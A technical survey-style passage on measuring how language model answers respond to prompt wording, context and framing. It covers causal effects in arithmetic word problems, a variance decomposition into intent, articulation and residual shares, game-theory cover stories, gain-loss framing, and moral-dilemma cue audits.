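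In three of the four conditions, reports that stated an assumption lost more than those that showed no awareness of a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are also harder to fill by guessing. The comparison involves different questions, so it doesn't show that stating assumptions made the reports worse.

Citations remained about as accurate when the questions were shortened. For GPT-5.4, the share of cited documents that supported the claims was 70.9% with the full questions and 68.8% with the shortest, a difference that was not statistically significant. A report can therefore cite documents that support its claims and still miss what the user wanted to know.

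One question was about using inhaled tranexamic acid to control bleeding after tonsil surgery. When Wen and colleagues removed the mention of surgery, DR Tulu wrote mainly about bleeding in the lungs, and its score fell from 83% to 42%. But the shortened question is a complete question about the drug's general uses, with no sign that a detail is missing. Scoring the report again, this time against the shortened question, would show whether DR Tulu did poor research or answered a broader question well.

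## Calculate how much each source contributes

Measures such as S and R count how often a model changes its answer after each kind of edit. They don't show how large the changes are, or how much of the variation in answers comes from the prompt's information, its wording or random sampling. Researchers have estimated these contributions in two ways. One uses a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which factors can influence others, to work out what each edit measures. The other divides the variance of a model's answers among these sources.

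### A causal graph for word problems

*A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning* (Stolfo, Jin and colleagues, 2022) presents a causal graph for arithmetic word problems. Each problem consists of numbers and text. The text determines the operations the solver needs, such as addition, and also includes surface wording, such as whether the story is about trees or sweets. The operations and the numbers together determine the correct result.

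A good solver's answer depends on the problem only through the correct result, so the numbers affect it along one path (numbers → correct result → answer). A language model's answer may also depend directly on the numbers or wording, for example because a certain number was common in its training text. A factor's total effect is its influence along all paths, and its direct effect is the influence that does not pass through the correct result.

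An experimenter estimates a factor's direct effect on the answer by changing the factor while keeping the correct result the same. Any change in the answer then can't be due to a change in the correct result. The table shows the four kinds of edit, with examples from the paper.

| Edit | Before | After | Effect estimated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New numbers, new result | 87 candies shared among 29 friends (3 each) | 35 candies shared among 5 friends (7 each) | Total effect of the numbers |
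| New numbers, same result | 13 buildings with 10 classrooms each (130) | 65 buildings with 2 classrooms each (130) | Direct effect of the numbers |
| New story, new operation | Sean has 23 whistles, 6 more than Charles, who has 17 | Jovana adds 6 pounds of shells to 23 (29) | Total effect of the text |
| New story, same operation | 6 cases of 17 T-shirts (102) | 17 friends on a ride that costs 6 tickets each (102) | Direct effect of the wording |

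Changing the operation requires changing some of the wording. Stolfo and colleagues therefore compared the total effect of the text with the direct effect of the wording to judge how strongly the operation influenced the answer.

An edit that changes the numbers but keeps the result is neither a context edit nor a necessary edit as defined here. In the courier problem, 8 parcels at \$3 cost as much as 6 parcels at \$4, so the total is still \$34. But the price and the number of parcels are task-necessary information, and a solver has to redo the calculation.

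### What the causal effects showed in older models

Stolfo and colleagues used 437 problem templates with two numbers and 307 with three. They turned each question into an unfinished statement, such as "the number of trees that he will have is", so that the model's next word would be its answer. The main experiment covered thirteen models, from GPT-2 to versions of GPT-3.

The paper's simpler measure of an effect was how often the model's most likely answer changed. Most models without instruction training changed their answers about as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. Davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, did much better on problems with two numbers. It changed its answer in 17% of cases where new numbers gave the same result. The paper reports a gap of 84% between its direct and total effects, which implies that it changed its answer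 almost every time the correct result changed.

With three numbers, Davinci-003's direct effect rose from 0.17 to 0.87. Stolfo and colleagues interpret this as brittleness, but a model that can't do a longer calculation would produce the same pattern, because its wrong guesses would vary with the numbers. The models also couldn't write out their working. Controls that contain only the calculation would help separate the two explanations.

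Their other measure was the relative change in confidence. If $P$ and $P'$ are the model's probabilities before and after the edit, and $g$ and $g'$ are the correct results, then

$$\delta = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P(g) - P'(g)}{P'(g)} + \frac{P'(g') - P(g')}{P(g')}\right)$$

This measure made some of the weaker models look far more discriminating. For the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, the total effect of the numbers was about 1,000 times the direct effect, even though its most likely answer changed almost equally often in both cases. Dividing by small probabilities can produce such a contrast. If the probability of the new correct result rises from 0.1% to 5%, the relative change is 49, but the model may still prefer a wrong answer.

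As a check, Stolfo and colleagues removed the question from the problems, and the total and direct effects became roughly equal, as they should for a model that can only guess. In a later test on Meta's first LLaMA models, the gap between the two effects grew with model size. Instruction training reduced both effects in the smallest LLaMA but barely changed the gap, which went from 9.0% to 9.5%. All these models date from 2023 or earlier, so the figures are mainly of historical interest, but the four kinds of edit work equally well on newer models.

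### Divide the variance into three parts

*Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* (Kunievsky and Evans, 2026) measures how much a model's answers depend on what the user wants to know (the intent) and how much they depend on the wording (the articulation). Ideally, prompts produce the same distribution of answers when their intent is the same (invariance) and different distributions when their intents differ (responsiveness). Here, both properties apply to many repeated answers instead of one.

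The method relies on the law of total variance. For answers sorted into groups, the law states that the overall variance equals the variance between the group averages plus the average variance within the groups. Let $v$ be a numerical answer, $I$ the intent and $p$ the prompt. Grouping the answers by intent gives

$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}_I(E[v \mid I]) + E_I[\text{Var}(v \mid I)]$$

The last term contains all the variation among answers to questions with the same intent. Grouping those answers by prompt divides it further:

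$$\text{Var}(v \mid I) = \text{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p]) + E_{p \mid I}[\text{Var}(v \mid p)]$$

Substituting this into the first equation gives three components:

$$\text{Var}(v) = \underbrace{\text{Var}_I(E[v \mid I])}_{\text{intent}} + \underbrace{E_I[\text{Var}_{p \mid I}(E[v \mid p])]}_{\text{articulation}} + \underbrace{E_I E_{p \mid I}[\text{Var}(v \mid p)]}_{\text{residual}}$$

Dividing each component by the total variance gives three shares that add up to 1: intent sensitivity (IS), articulation sensitivity (AS) and model uncertainty (MU). Model uncertainty is the residual, which includes variation from random sampling and reasonable variation when a question has no single answer.

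Kunievsky and Evans also calculate two summary scores. The meaningful variability share (MVS) is the part of the explained variation that comes from intent. The intent comprehension index (ICI) is the harmonic mean of MVS and IS:

$$\text{MVS} = \frac{\text{IS}}{\text{IS} + \text{AS}}, \qquad \text{ICI} = \frac{2 \times \text{MVS} \times \text{IS}}{\text{MVS} + \text{IS}}$$

### The courier problem as an example

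Suppose an experimenter writes the courier problem in two wordings, A and B, then makes a second version of each by adding the statement that two parcels travel free. The model answers each of the four prompts many times. The invented figures below are its mean answers, and the answers to each prompt have a variance of 2.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Mean | Correct answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
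| Original problem | \$34 | \$32 | \$33 | \$34 |
| Two parcels free | \$26 | \$28 | \$27 | \$26 |

The mean of all the answers is \$30, and each problem's mean is \$3 away from it, so the intent component is $(3^2 + 3^2)/2 = 9$. Within each problem, each wording's mean is \$1 away from the problem's mean, so the articulation component is 1. The residual is 2, and the total variance is 12.

The shares are therefore 75% for intent, 8% for articulation and 17% for the residual. Intent accounts for 9 / (9 + 1) = 90% of the explained part, and the ICI is 0.82.

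This calculation treats the four means as exact. If each came from only five answers, random variation would add about 0.2 to the articulation component on average, even if the wording had no effect. Kunievsky and Evans collected 25 answers per prompt and used analysis of variance, a standard way to correct for this.

### Make paraphrases by back-translation

The method requires many wordings of the same question, which Kunievsky and Evans produced by back-translation. GPT-4.1 translated each question through a series of structurally different languages and then back into English, which changed the words and grammar while mostly preserving the meaning. GPT-4.1 also rejected results whose meaning had changed. A program then chose ten varied wordings per question from the rest.

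Two people then compared 200 of these paraphrases with the originals. One judged that 95% kept the intent and the other 91%. In 12.5% of the pairs, at least one of them thought the intent had changed, and in 1.5% both did. Any real change of intent would count as articulation and make the model look more sensitive to wording than it is.

Back-translation could also understate the effect of wording in everyday use, because it produces tidy English without typing errors. In the experiments by Romanou and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's score fell by at most 0.4 points with paraphrases written by a model, far less than with typing errors and odd spacing.

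Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write estimation questions about transport, personal finance, health and nutrition, logistics, and social planning. Each question had 12 intents. One question asked how many bicycles cross a city's main bridge per hour, and its intents were different times, such as weekday mornings. The researchers chose questions without a known answer because these produce a wide range of plausible replies.

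Five open models, three LLaMA models from Meta and two Gemma models from Google, gave about 1.77 million answers. The paper mentions 24 questions across the five subjects, but the number of answers fits 24 questions per subject.

### Larger models responded more to intent

Intent accounted for about 20% of the variation in the two smallest models, LLaMA 3B and 8B, and about 50% in the larger ones. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma did about as well as the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA, so more parameters did not always help. The table shows three results that Kunievsky and Evans picked to illustrate different patterns.

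| Model and question | Intent | Articulation | Residual | ICI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3B, bicycles on a bridge | 3% | 4% | 93% | 0.06 |
| LLaMA 70B, daily waiting times | 76% | 14% | 9% | 0.80 |
| Gemma 27B, hours of event coordination | 16% | 69% | 14% | 0.18 |

MVS leaves out the residual, so a model can score high even when intent has little influence on its answers. A model with 18% intent and 2% articulation has an MVS of 90%, while one with 50% intent and 15% articulation has an MVS of 77%. The two smallest models had a higher MVS than the larger ones, but most of the small models' variation was residual, so their higher scores don't show that they followed intent better. The ICI includes the size of the intent share, and it was higher for the larger models.

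The Gemma result also shows why a high articulation share doesn't prove that a model is sensitive to context. The question was how many hours a month the social planning department of a mid-sized city spends on event coordination. Some wordings produced answers of around 40 hours, and others produced answers above 100. The question doesn't give the department's size or specify whether to add up the hours of all its staff. If one wording seemed to refer to a single employee and another to the whole department, both answers would be reasonable. The wording might affect a model much less if the prompt included the missing facts, as in the factorial experiments on codebooks.

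The residual share depends partly on the sampling settings. When Kunievsky and Evans lowered the temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 0.2, it shrank, especially for the small models. In the courier example, removing all random variation would raise the intent share from 75% to 90% without changing the mean answers. Shares can therefore be compared between models only if the sampling settings are the same.

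### Answers that are categories

Variance has no clear meaning for answers such as "approve" and "reject", so Kunievsky and Evans replace it with entropy, a measure of how unpredictable an answer is. The intent share is then the fraction of entropy that goes away when we know the intent, and the articulation share is the further fraction that goes away when we also know the exact wording.

They tried this on two lending tasks. In one, the models approved or rejected a loan, and in the other they rated its risk from 1 to 5. Each task had 12 applicant profiles and ten wordings. Most of the variation in the small LLaMA models was residual, meaning they often gave the same applicant different decisions under the same wording. The Gemma models responded mainly to the applicant's details. The 70-billion-parameter LLaMA also responded to these details, but some wordings made it noticeably more or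 less favourable to the same applicant.

These estimates come from the observed frequencies, so the wording will seem to have some influence even if it has none. For a nearly even yes-or-no decision, with ten wordings and 25 answers to each, chance alone would produce an articulation share of about 2.6%. An experimenter can estimate this noise floor by randomly shuffling the answers for each applicant among the wordings and recalculating the share.

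### A high share can hide a weak response

A perfect solver would always answer \$34 to the original courier problem and \$26 when two parcels travel free. Each answer is \$4 from their average, so the intent component would be 16. The model in the example has an intent component of only 9 because its mean answers are \$6 apart instead of \$8. It responds too weakly to the free parcels, even though intent accounts for 75% of its total variation and 90% of the explained part.

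The shares can't show this because they compare the model's response to intent with the rest of the variation in its answers, not with the correct answers. They also don't measure the direction of that response. If the model's mean answers were \$27 for the original problem and \$33 for the version with free parcels, the shares would stay the same, even though the model would charge more for fewer parcels.

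Kunievsky and Evans accept that their method measures consistency, not correctness. They give the example of a model trained on economic data from 2020, which might answer questions about 2023 consistently but with outdated figures. When the correct answers are known, the experimenter should report accuracy and the size of the response next to the shares.

### The share depends on the chosen problems

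An experimenter can raise the intent share by choosing problems whose answers are further apart. Suppose five parcels travel free instead of two, so the correct answer is \$14, and the model's mean answer is \$13. The means for the two problems are now \$20 apart, so the intent component is 100. If the other components stay at 1 and 2, the intent share rises from 75% to 97%, although the wording affects the answers as much as before.

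Models that answer the same questions can still be compared fairly, but comparisons between subject areas are weaker. Kunievsky and Evans found that wording mattered more in social planning than in health, transport or personal finance, but this may only be because the 12 social planning intents called for more similar answers.

Romanou and colleagues calculated a related share by dividing the variation in correctness into differences between questions and differences between harmlessly edited versions of the same question. The edits accounted for roughly half of the variation in most open models and more than 25% in the commercial ones. These figures are upper limits because they ran each prompt only once.

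Their share also depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. If a model answers every question correctly in 95% of its versions, the share is 100%, because no question is harder for the model than any other. If it always fails the same half of the questions and always answers the rest correctly, the share is zero. A high share therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers often change, so the experimenter should also report how often they do.

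How much a source contributes also depends on the outcome measured. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) found that prompts accounted for 36% of the variation in originality but only 4% of the variation in fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas. Some of the prompts assigned a persona or restricted the format of the reply, which changed the task as well as its presentation.

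### Averages hide interactions and rare failures

In the courier example, wording B lowers the model's mean answer by \$2 for the original problem and raises it by \$2 when two parcels travel free. These effects average to zero, so an experimenter who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that the change in wording is harmless. Both mean answers are correct with wording A, which puts them \$8 apart, but wording B halves that difference to \$4. The model's weak response to the free parcels therefore comes entirely from wording B.

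The articulation component does include this interaction, but its value doesn't identify the kind of effect. It would also be 1 if wording B lowered both answers by \$2.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) presents a decomposition that includes interactions between pairs of factors, such as questions and prompts, but assumes that no effect depends on three factors at once. Averaging over more questions, wordings and repeated answers reduces the uncertainty each contributes, but not the influence of fixed choices such as the temperature or scoring method. An experimenter has to vary those choices separately and report how much the result changes.

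Harmless edits can also interact. When Romanou and colleagues applied pairs of edits to MMLU questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, fell by up to about 45%, far more than after any single edit. The order of the edits also mattered. Adding up the separate effects would therefore give a poor estimate of how the model handles a prompt with several flaws.

A rare but serious failure can produce the same variance as a small, common one. Suppose 99 wordings of the courier problem produce a mean answer of \$34 and one produces \$24, perhaps because the model overlooks the fee. The articulation component is 0.99, almost the same as in the example, where every wording moves the answer by \$1 from the average. But a user who happens to choose the bad wording is much worse off, because the answer is \$10 lower than usual.

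Average accuracy can hide a similar problem. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on yes-or-no questions about words such as "probably" and "might". A model that always answers "yes" gets a respectable average if "yes" is usually correct. The paper therefore calculates accuracy separately for questions whose correct answer is "yes" and questions whose correct answer is "no", and reports the lower of the two. Only 9 of the models did better than chance by this measure.

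Hasan and colleagues also found accuracy gaps of up to 64 points between ways of writing the same negation, such as "Is it incorrect that" and "Is it not correct that". They treat the two as equivalent, but in everyday English "Is it not correct that...?" often invites the answer "yes". Some of the gap may therefore come from ambiguity in the question.

### What to report

A report should give each component in its original units as well as its share, so readers can see whether a share is large because that component is large or because the others are small. The table lists what else to include, with entries for the courier example that assume the model answered each prompt 25 times.

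| Item | What to include | Courier example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Edit families | The kinds of edit, how many of each, and how people checked them | One rewording and one necessary edit, both checked by recomputing the answer |
| Effect per family | The size and direction of each effect, next to the correct change where one exists | Free parcels lower the mean answer by \$6 instead of \$8, and rewording changes it by \$0 on average |
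| Interaction | How the effect of one edit depends on the others | Free parcels lower the answer by \$8 with wording A but by \$4 with wording B |
| Noise floor | The difference expected between two runs of the same prompt | About \$0.32 between two means |
| Per-question changes | The distribution of changes across questions, including the worst tenth | −\$2 for the original problem and +\$2 with free parcels |

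## Handle tasks where context may be evidence or no answer is agreed

The courier problem has one correct answer, so anyone can check whether an edit changed it. No such check exists for questions like whether to cooperate with a rival, take a gamble or break a rule to help someone. An experimenter who rewords these questions needs a norm, a standard for which changes in the answers count as deviations. The table lists three common norms.

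| Norm | What counts as a deviation | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payoff table | A choice that earns fewer points than another would | The points cover everything the player cares about |
| Equivalence rule | Different choices after two descriptions of the same options | Both descriptions give the reader the same information |
| Human judgement | A choice, or a change of choice, that people would not make | The people are well informed and their own reactions are sound |

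The physicians who judged the rewritten patient messages are an example of the third norm.

### What a payoff table can settle

A payoff table lists the points each player gets for every combination of choices. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players decide at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. *Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) used the following points, with your own listed first.

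| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns you 2 points more if the other player cooperates and 1 point more if they defect. If you care only about your own points and will never play again, you should defect, whatever story surrounds the game. But if you also care about the other player's points, you may have a good reason to cooperate, and no one can tell from the payoff table alone that cooperating was a mistake.

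In other games, the best choice depends on what the other player will probably do, and the story can be evidence about that. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) gives points for two such games. In the Stag Hunt, both players get 10 if they cooperate and 3 if they defect, while a lone cooperator gets 2 and a lone defector gets 5. If the other player cooperates with probability $q$, cooperating is better when

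$$10q + 2(1-q) > 5q + 3(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q > \tfrac{1}{6}$$

In Snowdrift, also called Chicken, mutual cooperation pays 5 each and mutual defection 2 each, while a lone cooperator gets 3 and a lone defector gets 10. Cooperating is then better when

$$5q + 3(1-q) > 10q + 2(1-q), \quad \text{so} \quad q < \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Suppose the other player in the story is a friend, and therefore more likely to cooperate. For a player who wants only points, this is a reason to cooperate in the Stag Hunt but to defect in Snowdrift. If a model cooperates more with friends in both games, the prediction that a friend will cooperate cannot fully explain its behavior.

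### Four games and five cover stories

Lorè and Heydari (2023), in *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models*, added a fourth game to these three, in which cooperating always earns more, and paired each game with five cover stories, ranging from a summit between heads of state to a chat between friends. Every prompt stated the points, and each of the 20 combinations ran 300 times on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA-2.

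GPT-4's choices depended mainly on the game, except that it always cooperated when the story was about friends. In both the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, a player who wants only points and expects a friend to cooperate would defect. GPT-4's explanations emphasized the long-term relationship, although this contradicted the description of the game. It may have treated the friendship as a reason to value something other than points, as many people would.

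Lorè and Heydari also ranked the games and stories by how much each helped predict a model's choices. The five stories ranked highest for GPT-3.5, so Lorè and Heydari describe the model as highly sensitive to context. But the published scores for GPT-3.5 add up to only about 0.05, compared with 0.88 for GPT-4, on a scale where 1 would mean that game and story together predict every choice. GPT-3.5 defected most of the time regardless of the game or story, so its sensitivity to the story was large only compared with its sensitivity to the game.

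*Same Game, Different Story* kept the payoffs fixed and compared a story about business with one about friends. Cooperation was 30.7 percentage points higher in the story about friends, averaged over three models and four games. This estimate comes from reconstructed published rates instead of new runs, and it includes a precautionary 30% reduction. The games and stories match those of Lorè and Heydari, so the estimate probably rests on much of the same evidence. An average over four games also can't show whether the models cooperated more in games where a friend's likely cooperation was a reason to defect.

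### Stories that leave out the points

Robinson and Burden wanted more realistic prompts, so they had Llama 3.3 70B write stories based on their payoff table but told it not to state the points. The stories varied in topic, in whether the setting was real or imaginary, and in whether the players were allies, enemies or neutral. There were 100 stories for each combination. GPT-4o cooperated with allies in 72% of cases, with neutral players in 61% and with enemies in 44%. Llama 3.3 varied less, from 54% with allies to 40% with enemies.

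GPT-4o cooperated in 59% of stories overall, whether the setting was real or imaginary. But in stories about allies in fifth-century politics, its cooperation fell from 98% in the real world to 37% in an imaginary one. Increases in other topics offset this drop in the average.

Which of these choices were deviations is hard to tell, because the prompt doesn't give the points. In one story, the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund each choose between strict and flexible loans. If both choose strict loans, they have "a moderate level of success". If only one chooses flexible loans, it gains some short-term reputation or influence. A reader might reasonably value the success more than the brief gain, and would then be playing a different game from the one in the table. The payoffs are task-necessary information under this norm, so the prompt is underspecified.

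Robinson and Burden can partly reply that models' choices varied just as much when the models recognized the story as a Prisoner's Dilemma. But recognizing the kind of game isn't enough to determine how much each outcome is worth, or whether to care about an ally.

One remedy is to state the payoffs as numbers. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested this with 14 models, using everyday scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken. Choices that fit a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing their choice alone, became 7.7 points more common, while choices that maximized the players' combined benefit became 10.6 points less common. The numbers supplied missing information, but they also made the scenarios look like game theory exercises, and models may have switched to the answer usually expected in such exercises. A matched control could add equally prominent numbers that don't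 affect the payoffs, such as the size of each organization's staff.

In standard game theory, multiplying every payoff by the same positive constant should not change anyone's choice, provided the payoffs measure everything of value. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) tested five models at ten scales and found that cooperation varied markedly in all of them. Payoffs stated as amounts of money may not meet that condition, since a person might sensibly cooperate for goodwill when 5 cents are at stake and defect when \$5,000 is. An experimenter who relies on this norm should describe the payoffs as points and state that nothing else matters.

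Changing the story around a task can affect what a model chooses without affecting every other property that researchers measure. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) told models all the payoffs of a repeated game and showed them its history. A linear probe on the models' activations usually estimated hidden facts, such as the opponent's strategy, more accurately than the models did when asked. This was still true when the researchers presented the game as a financial decision.

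### Gains, losses and the equivalence rule

The equivalence rule can be applied without deciding which choice is better. Suppose 600 people are in danger, and one programme will certainly save 200 of them. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves nobody. Both save 200 people on average, so the choice may depend on a person's attitude to risk. But someone who chooses the safe programme when it is described as "200 people are saved" should also choose it when it is described as "400 people will die", as long as both phrases describe the same outcome.

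Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, tested this in November 2026 with four scenarios (a disease outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire), each presented in both gain and loss wording. Seven cards gave more information about the two options. The model had to choose without seeing any cards in some runs, and could first pick up to two, three or four to read in others. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose the safe option under gain wording than under loss wording.

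| Model | No cards | 2 cards | 3 cards | 4 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

Without cards, the gaps ranged from 27 to 79 points. All six were smaller at 2 cards, but the gaps for Qwen3 and GPT-4o-mini grew again as the card limit rose. Chandramouli and Gernand decided in advance to treat a gap as practically small only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 results with cards, only GPT-4.1 at 4 cards and Qwen3 at 2 cards met this standard.

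All six models answered without a separate reasoning stage. Chandramouli and Gernand cite another study in which reasoning models were largely insensitive to gain and loss wording, so the figures may not apply to such models.

### Why the gap might shrink after reading more

The cards added facts, such as costs, timing and side effects, but other features of the cards could also have made models less sensitive to the wording. Some cards only restated the outcomes in other words, which could have helped a model work out what the options meant. The cards also used both wordings. The "Benefits" card described what each option would save and the "Worst case" card what it would lose, so a model that opened both saw the outcomes described as both gains and losses.

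A fourth possible explanation is that the content of the cards pushed models towards the safe option. Most of the added facts counted against the gamble, and models opened the "Worst case" card in at least 90% of runs at the higher limits. Without cards, models already chose the safe option 83% to 100% of the time under gain wording, so the cards could raise that rate only slightly. They could raise it much more under loss wording, which would close the gap even if the wording mattered as much as before.

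The results for Gemini 2.5 Flash show how this could happen. Its gap fell from 27 points to 7, but a regression that measured the effect on the odds of a safe choice gave the same estimate with no cards and with 4 cards. A model can also get a gap near zero by always choosing the safe option. To test responsiveness as well, an experimenter could reduce the number saved for certain from 200 to 20 and check whether the model switches to the gamble.

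The number of steps also differed between conditions. Models answered immediately in the condition without cards, but picked cards before answering in the others. Using several sets of cards would help to separate these explanations.

| Cards | Example for the outbreak | What the comparison isolates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Irrelevant details | Both programmes have a blue logo | The extra step |
| Balanced new facts | Both programmes start on Monday | Added facts |
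| Outcomes in the same wording | The safe programme saves 200 people | Restatement |
| Outcomes in the opposite wording | Under the safe programme, 400 people die | Sight of both wordings |

The model would have to read assigned cards, because if it chose its own, the amount and kind of information could vary together. If only the opposite wording closed the gap, added facts would not be the reason it closed.

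### Check that two descriptions are equivalent

For GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, nearly all the remaining gap came from the outbreak scenario with loss wording. They chose the safe programme in 73% and 66% of those runs after opening cards, compared with at least 96.7% in every other scenario. Excluding the outbreak scenario, their gaps were 3 points or less.

Chandramouli and Gernand point out that the two outbreak versions may not describe the same outcomes. "200 people are saved for certain" leaves the fate of the other 400 unstated, so a reader could take it to mean that at least 200 will survive. "400 people will die for certain" rules this out. A careful reader might therefore choose the safe programme more often in the first version. The models may also have reacted to the mention of death or remembered a textbook problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. Writing "exactly 200 people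 are saved and exactly 400 die" in one version, and the same two facts in reverse order in the other, would remove the ambiguity.

The same doubt affects larger tests. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) rewrote dilemmas about medicine, law, morals and personal relationships in ways meant to leave the facts unchanged. They compared each rewrite with a plain paraphrase to account for changes that any rewording would cause. In three small open models, descriptions that stressed particular values changed 36% to 47% of decisions, compared with 18% to 22% for paraphrases. More vivid descriptions changed decisions no more often than paraphrases did.

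One value-based rewrite turns "a post with harmful ideology" into "a contested idea raising an open debate". This drops the claim that the ideology is harmful, which matters a great deal to someone deciding whether to remove the post. Another kind of rewrite describes one option's consequences as immediate and the other's as distant, which may also change what a reader knows. A language model rated the rewrites highly for preserving facts, and its ratings agreed fairly well with people's. But some rewrites could still change a decisive fact even if the average rating is high, so the extra flips are an upper estimate of the effect of presentation alone.

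### Human judgement in moral dilemmas

In moral dilemmas, people may not agree on which edits are context edits. Someone who would never smuggle medicine for a stranger might do so for their own child. The relationship is task-necessary information if people have special duties to family, but it is irrelevant on a strictly impartial view. An experimenter can avoid choosing between moral theories by measuring how an edit changes people's judgements and comparing this with how it changes models' judgements.

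Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, added context to 302 dilemmas in which one action breaks a moral rule. The context was either the benefits of breaking the rule, a vivid account of someone's suffering, or a close relationship with the person affected. Across the 22 models, most shifts were 5 to 15 percentage points towards breaking the rule.

A survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas found shifts in the same direction. People responded most to relationships (12.2 points), then to suffering (10.5) and benefits (8.3), whereas most models responded most to benefits. Models that gave similar answers to people on the original dilemmas didn't necessarily react to context in a similar way. One model agreed with people on only 35% of the originals, but its shifts across dilemmas were closer to theirs than the shifts of several models that agreed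 with people more often.

Human judgement therefore provides two norms, one for the answer and one for how the answer changes, and a model can meet either without the other. Both describe what people do, which may not be what they should do. For example, people tend to prefer the safe option when outcomes are worded as gains and the gamble when the same outcomes are worded as losses. An experimenter who used people's immediate reactions as the norm would accept this effect, which is a deviation under the equivalence rule.

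### Relevant and irrelevant cues of the same form

In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*, Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) asked models which of two groups to save from death, such as five young people or six old people. They then added a cue favouring one group and, in a separate prompt, the same cue favouring the other. The cues changed choice rates by 15 points on average, compared with 1.1 points from rerunning the original prompts.

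To test whether models responded to what the cues meant, Blandfort and colleagues wrote matched controls for four types of cue. Each control named the same group in a similar sentence but had no bearing on the choice.

| Type | Informative cue | Irrelevant cue |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survey | People preferred saving group A over group B | Group A listen to more jazz than group B |
| User's preference | I would prefer to save this group | I would prefer this group to go first in a board game |
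| Emotional appeal | I'd be really happy if you favoured this group | I'd be really happy if this group preferred the colour purple |
| Weak evidence | I think I heard that people tend to prefer saving this group | I think I heard something about this group recently |

They measured each shift in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of choosing the named group. A shift of 1 would move a choice rate from 50% to about 73%, and a shift of 2 to about 88%. The averages below are calculated from their figures for the four types.

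| Model | Informative | Irrelevant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 1.87 | 0.71 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.64 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 0.39 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.54 | 2.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, told to think step by step | 0.49 | 0.15 |

DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 responded about twice as strongly or more to the informative cue as to the other, with or without reasoning. Llama did so only when told to reason step by step. Without that instruction, the remark about jazz shifted its choices more than the survey about whom to save did.

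These figures don't include the direction of the shifts, so they can't show whether a model that separates the cues also responds to them sensibly. When GPT-5.2 answered without reasoning, 75% of its statistically significant shifts in this task went against the cue. It seems to have detected which sentences were relevant but often overcorrected.

Meaningless additions to prompts also had some effect, even when models reasoned. Blandfort and colleagues added random characters or a false sum and made 18 comparisons per model. They found no significant shifts for DeepSeek, 3 for GPT-5.2 and 8 for Llama. The false sum lowered GPT-5.2's preference for saving poor people over rich people by about 11% and made it choose the larger group more often. Random characters contain no evidence about whom to save, so at least some of this sensitivity is a fault.

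### Tone and framing can be evidence

Informative cues are harder to judge because a reader may have good reason to respond to them. A patient who sounds hesitant may be less sure of their symptoms. A doctor who stresses the risk of death may be hinting that she would advise against the operation. Removing the tone or framing from such a message removes information, and a model that ignored those cues would interpret the message less accurately.

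This objection is strong for another of Blandfort and colleagues' tests, which adapts BBQ, a benchmark for social bias. A BBQ question may ask whether a grandmother or her grandson was uncomfortable using a phone, without giving any information that settles it. The correct answer in the original is that nobody can tell, but the adapted version removes that option. If the user adds that the answer probably involves young people, this remark is the only evidence in the prompt. Following it is reasonable, but any resulting change in the model's answer counts towards the test's average shift of 17.7 points.

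Worked examples raise the same problem. When all three examples favoured the same group, reasoning models often inferred that the task had a hidden rule and followed it. In most tasks, examples are meant to teach a rule. Blandfort and colleagues accept that sensitivity to context can be appropriate, but leave open how to tell acceptable cases from unacceptable ones.

Their use of opposite cues gives a partial test. If $A$ and $B$ are the claims that one or the other option is better, and $c$ is a cue, Bayes' rule gives

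$$\log\frac{P(A \mid c)}{P(B \mid c)} = \log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} + \log\frac{P(c \mid A)}{P(c \mid B)}$$

The last term is the strength of the evidence. Two cues that are equally good evidence for opposite options should shift the log-odds by equal amounts in opposite directions. GPT-5.2 without reasoning chose to save old people in 42% of cases. This fell to 11% when the user said they preferred to save the young, but it also fell, to 26%, when the user said they preferred to save the old. It is hard to see how both remarks could be evidence for saving the young. The test is rough, since choice rates are not beliefs, and a survey that favours the rich may deserve a different weight from one that favours the poor.

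### State the fact or ask informed people

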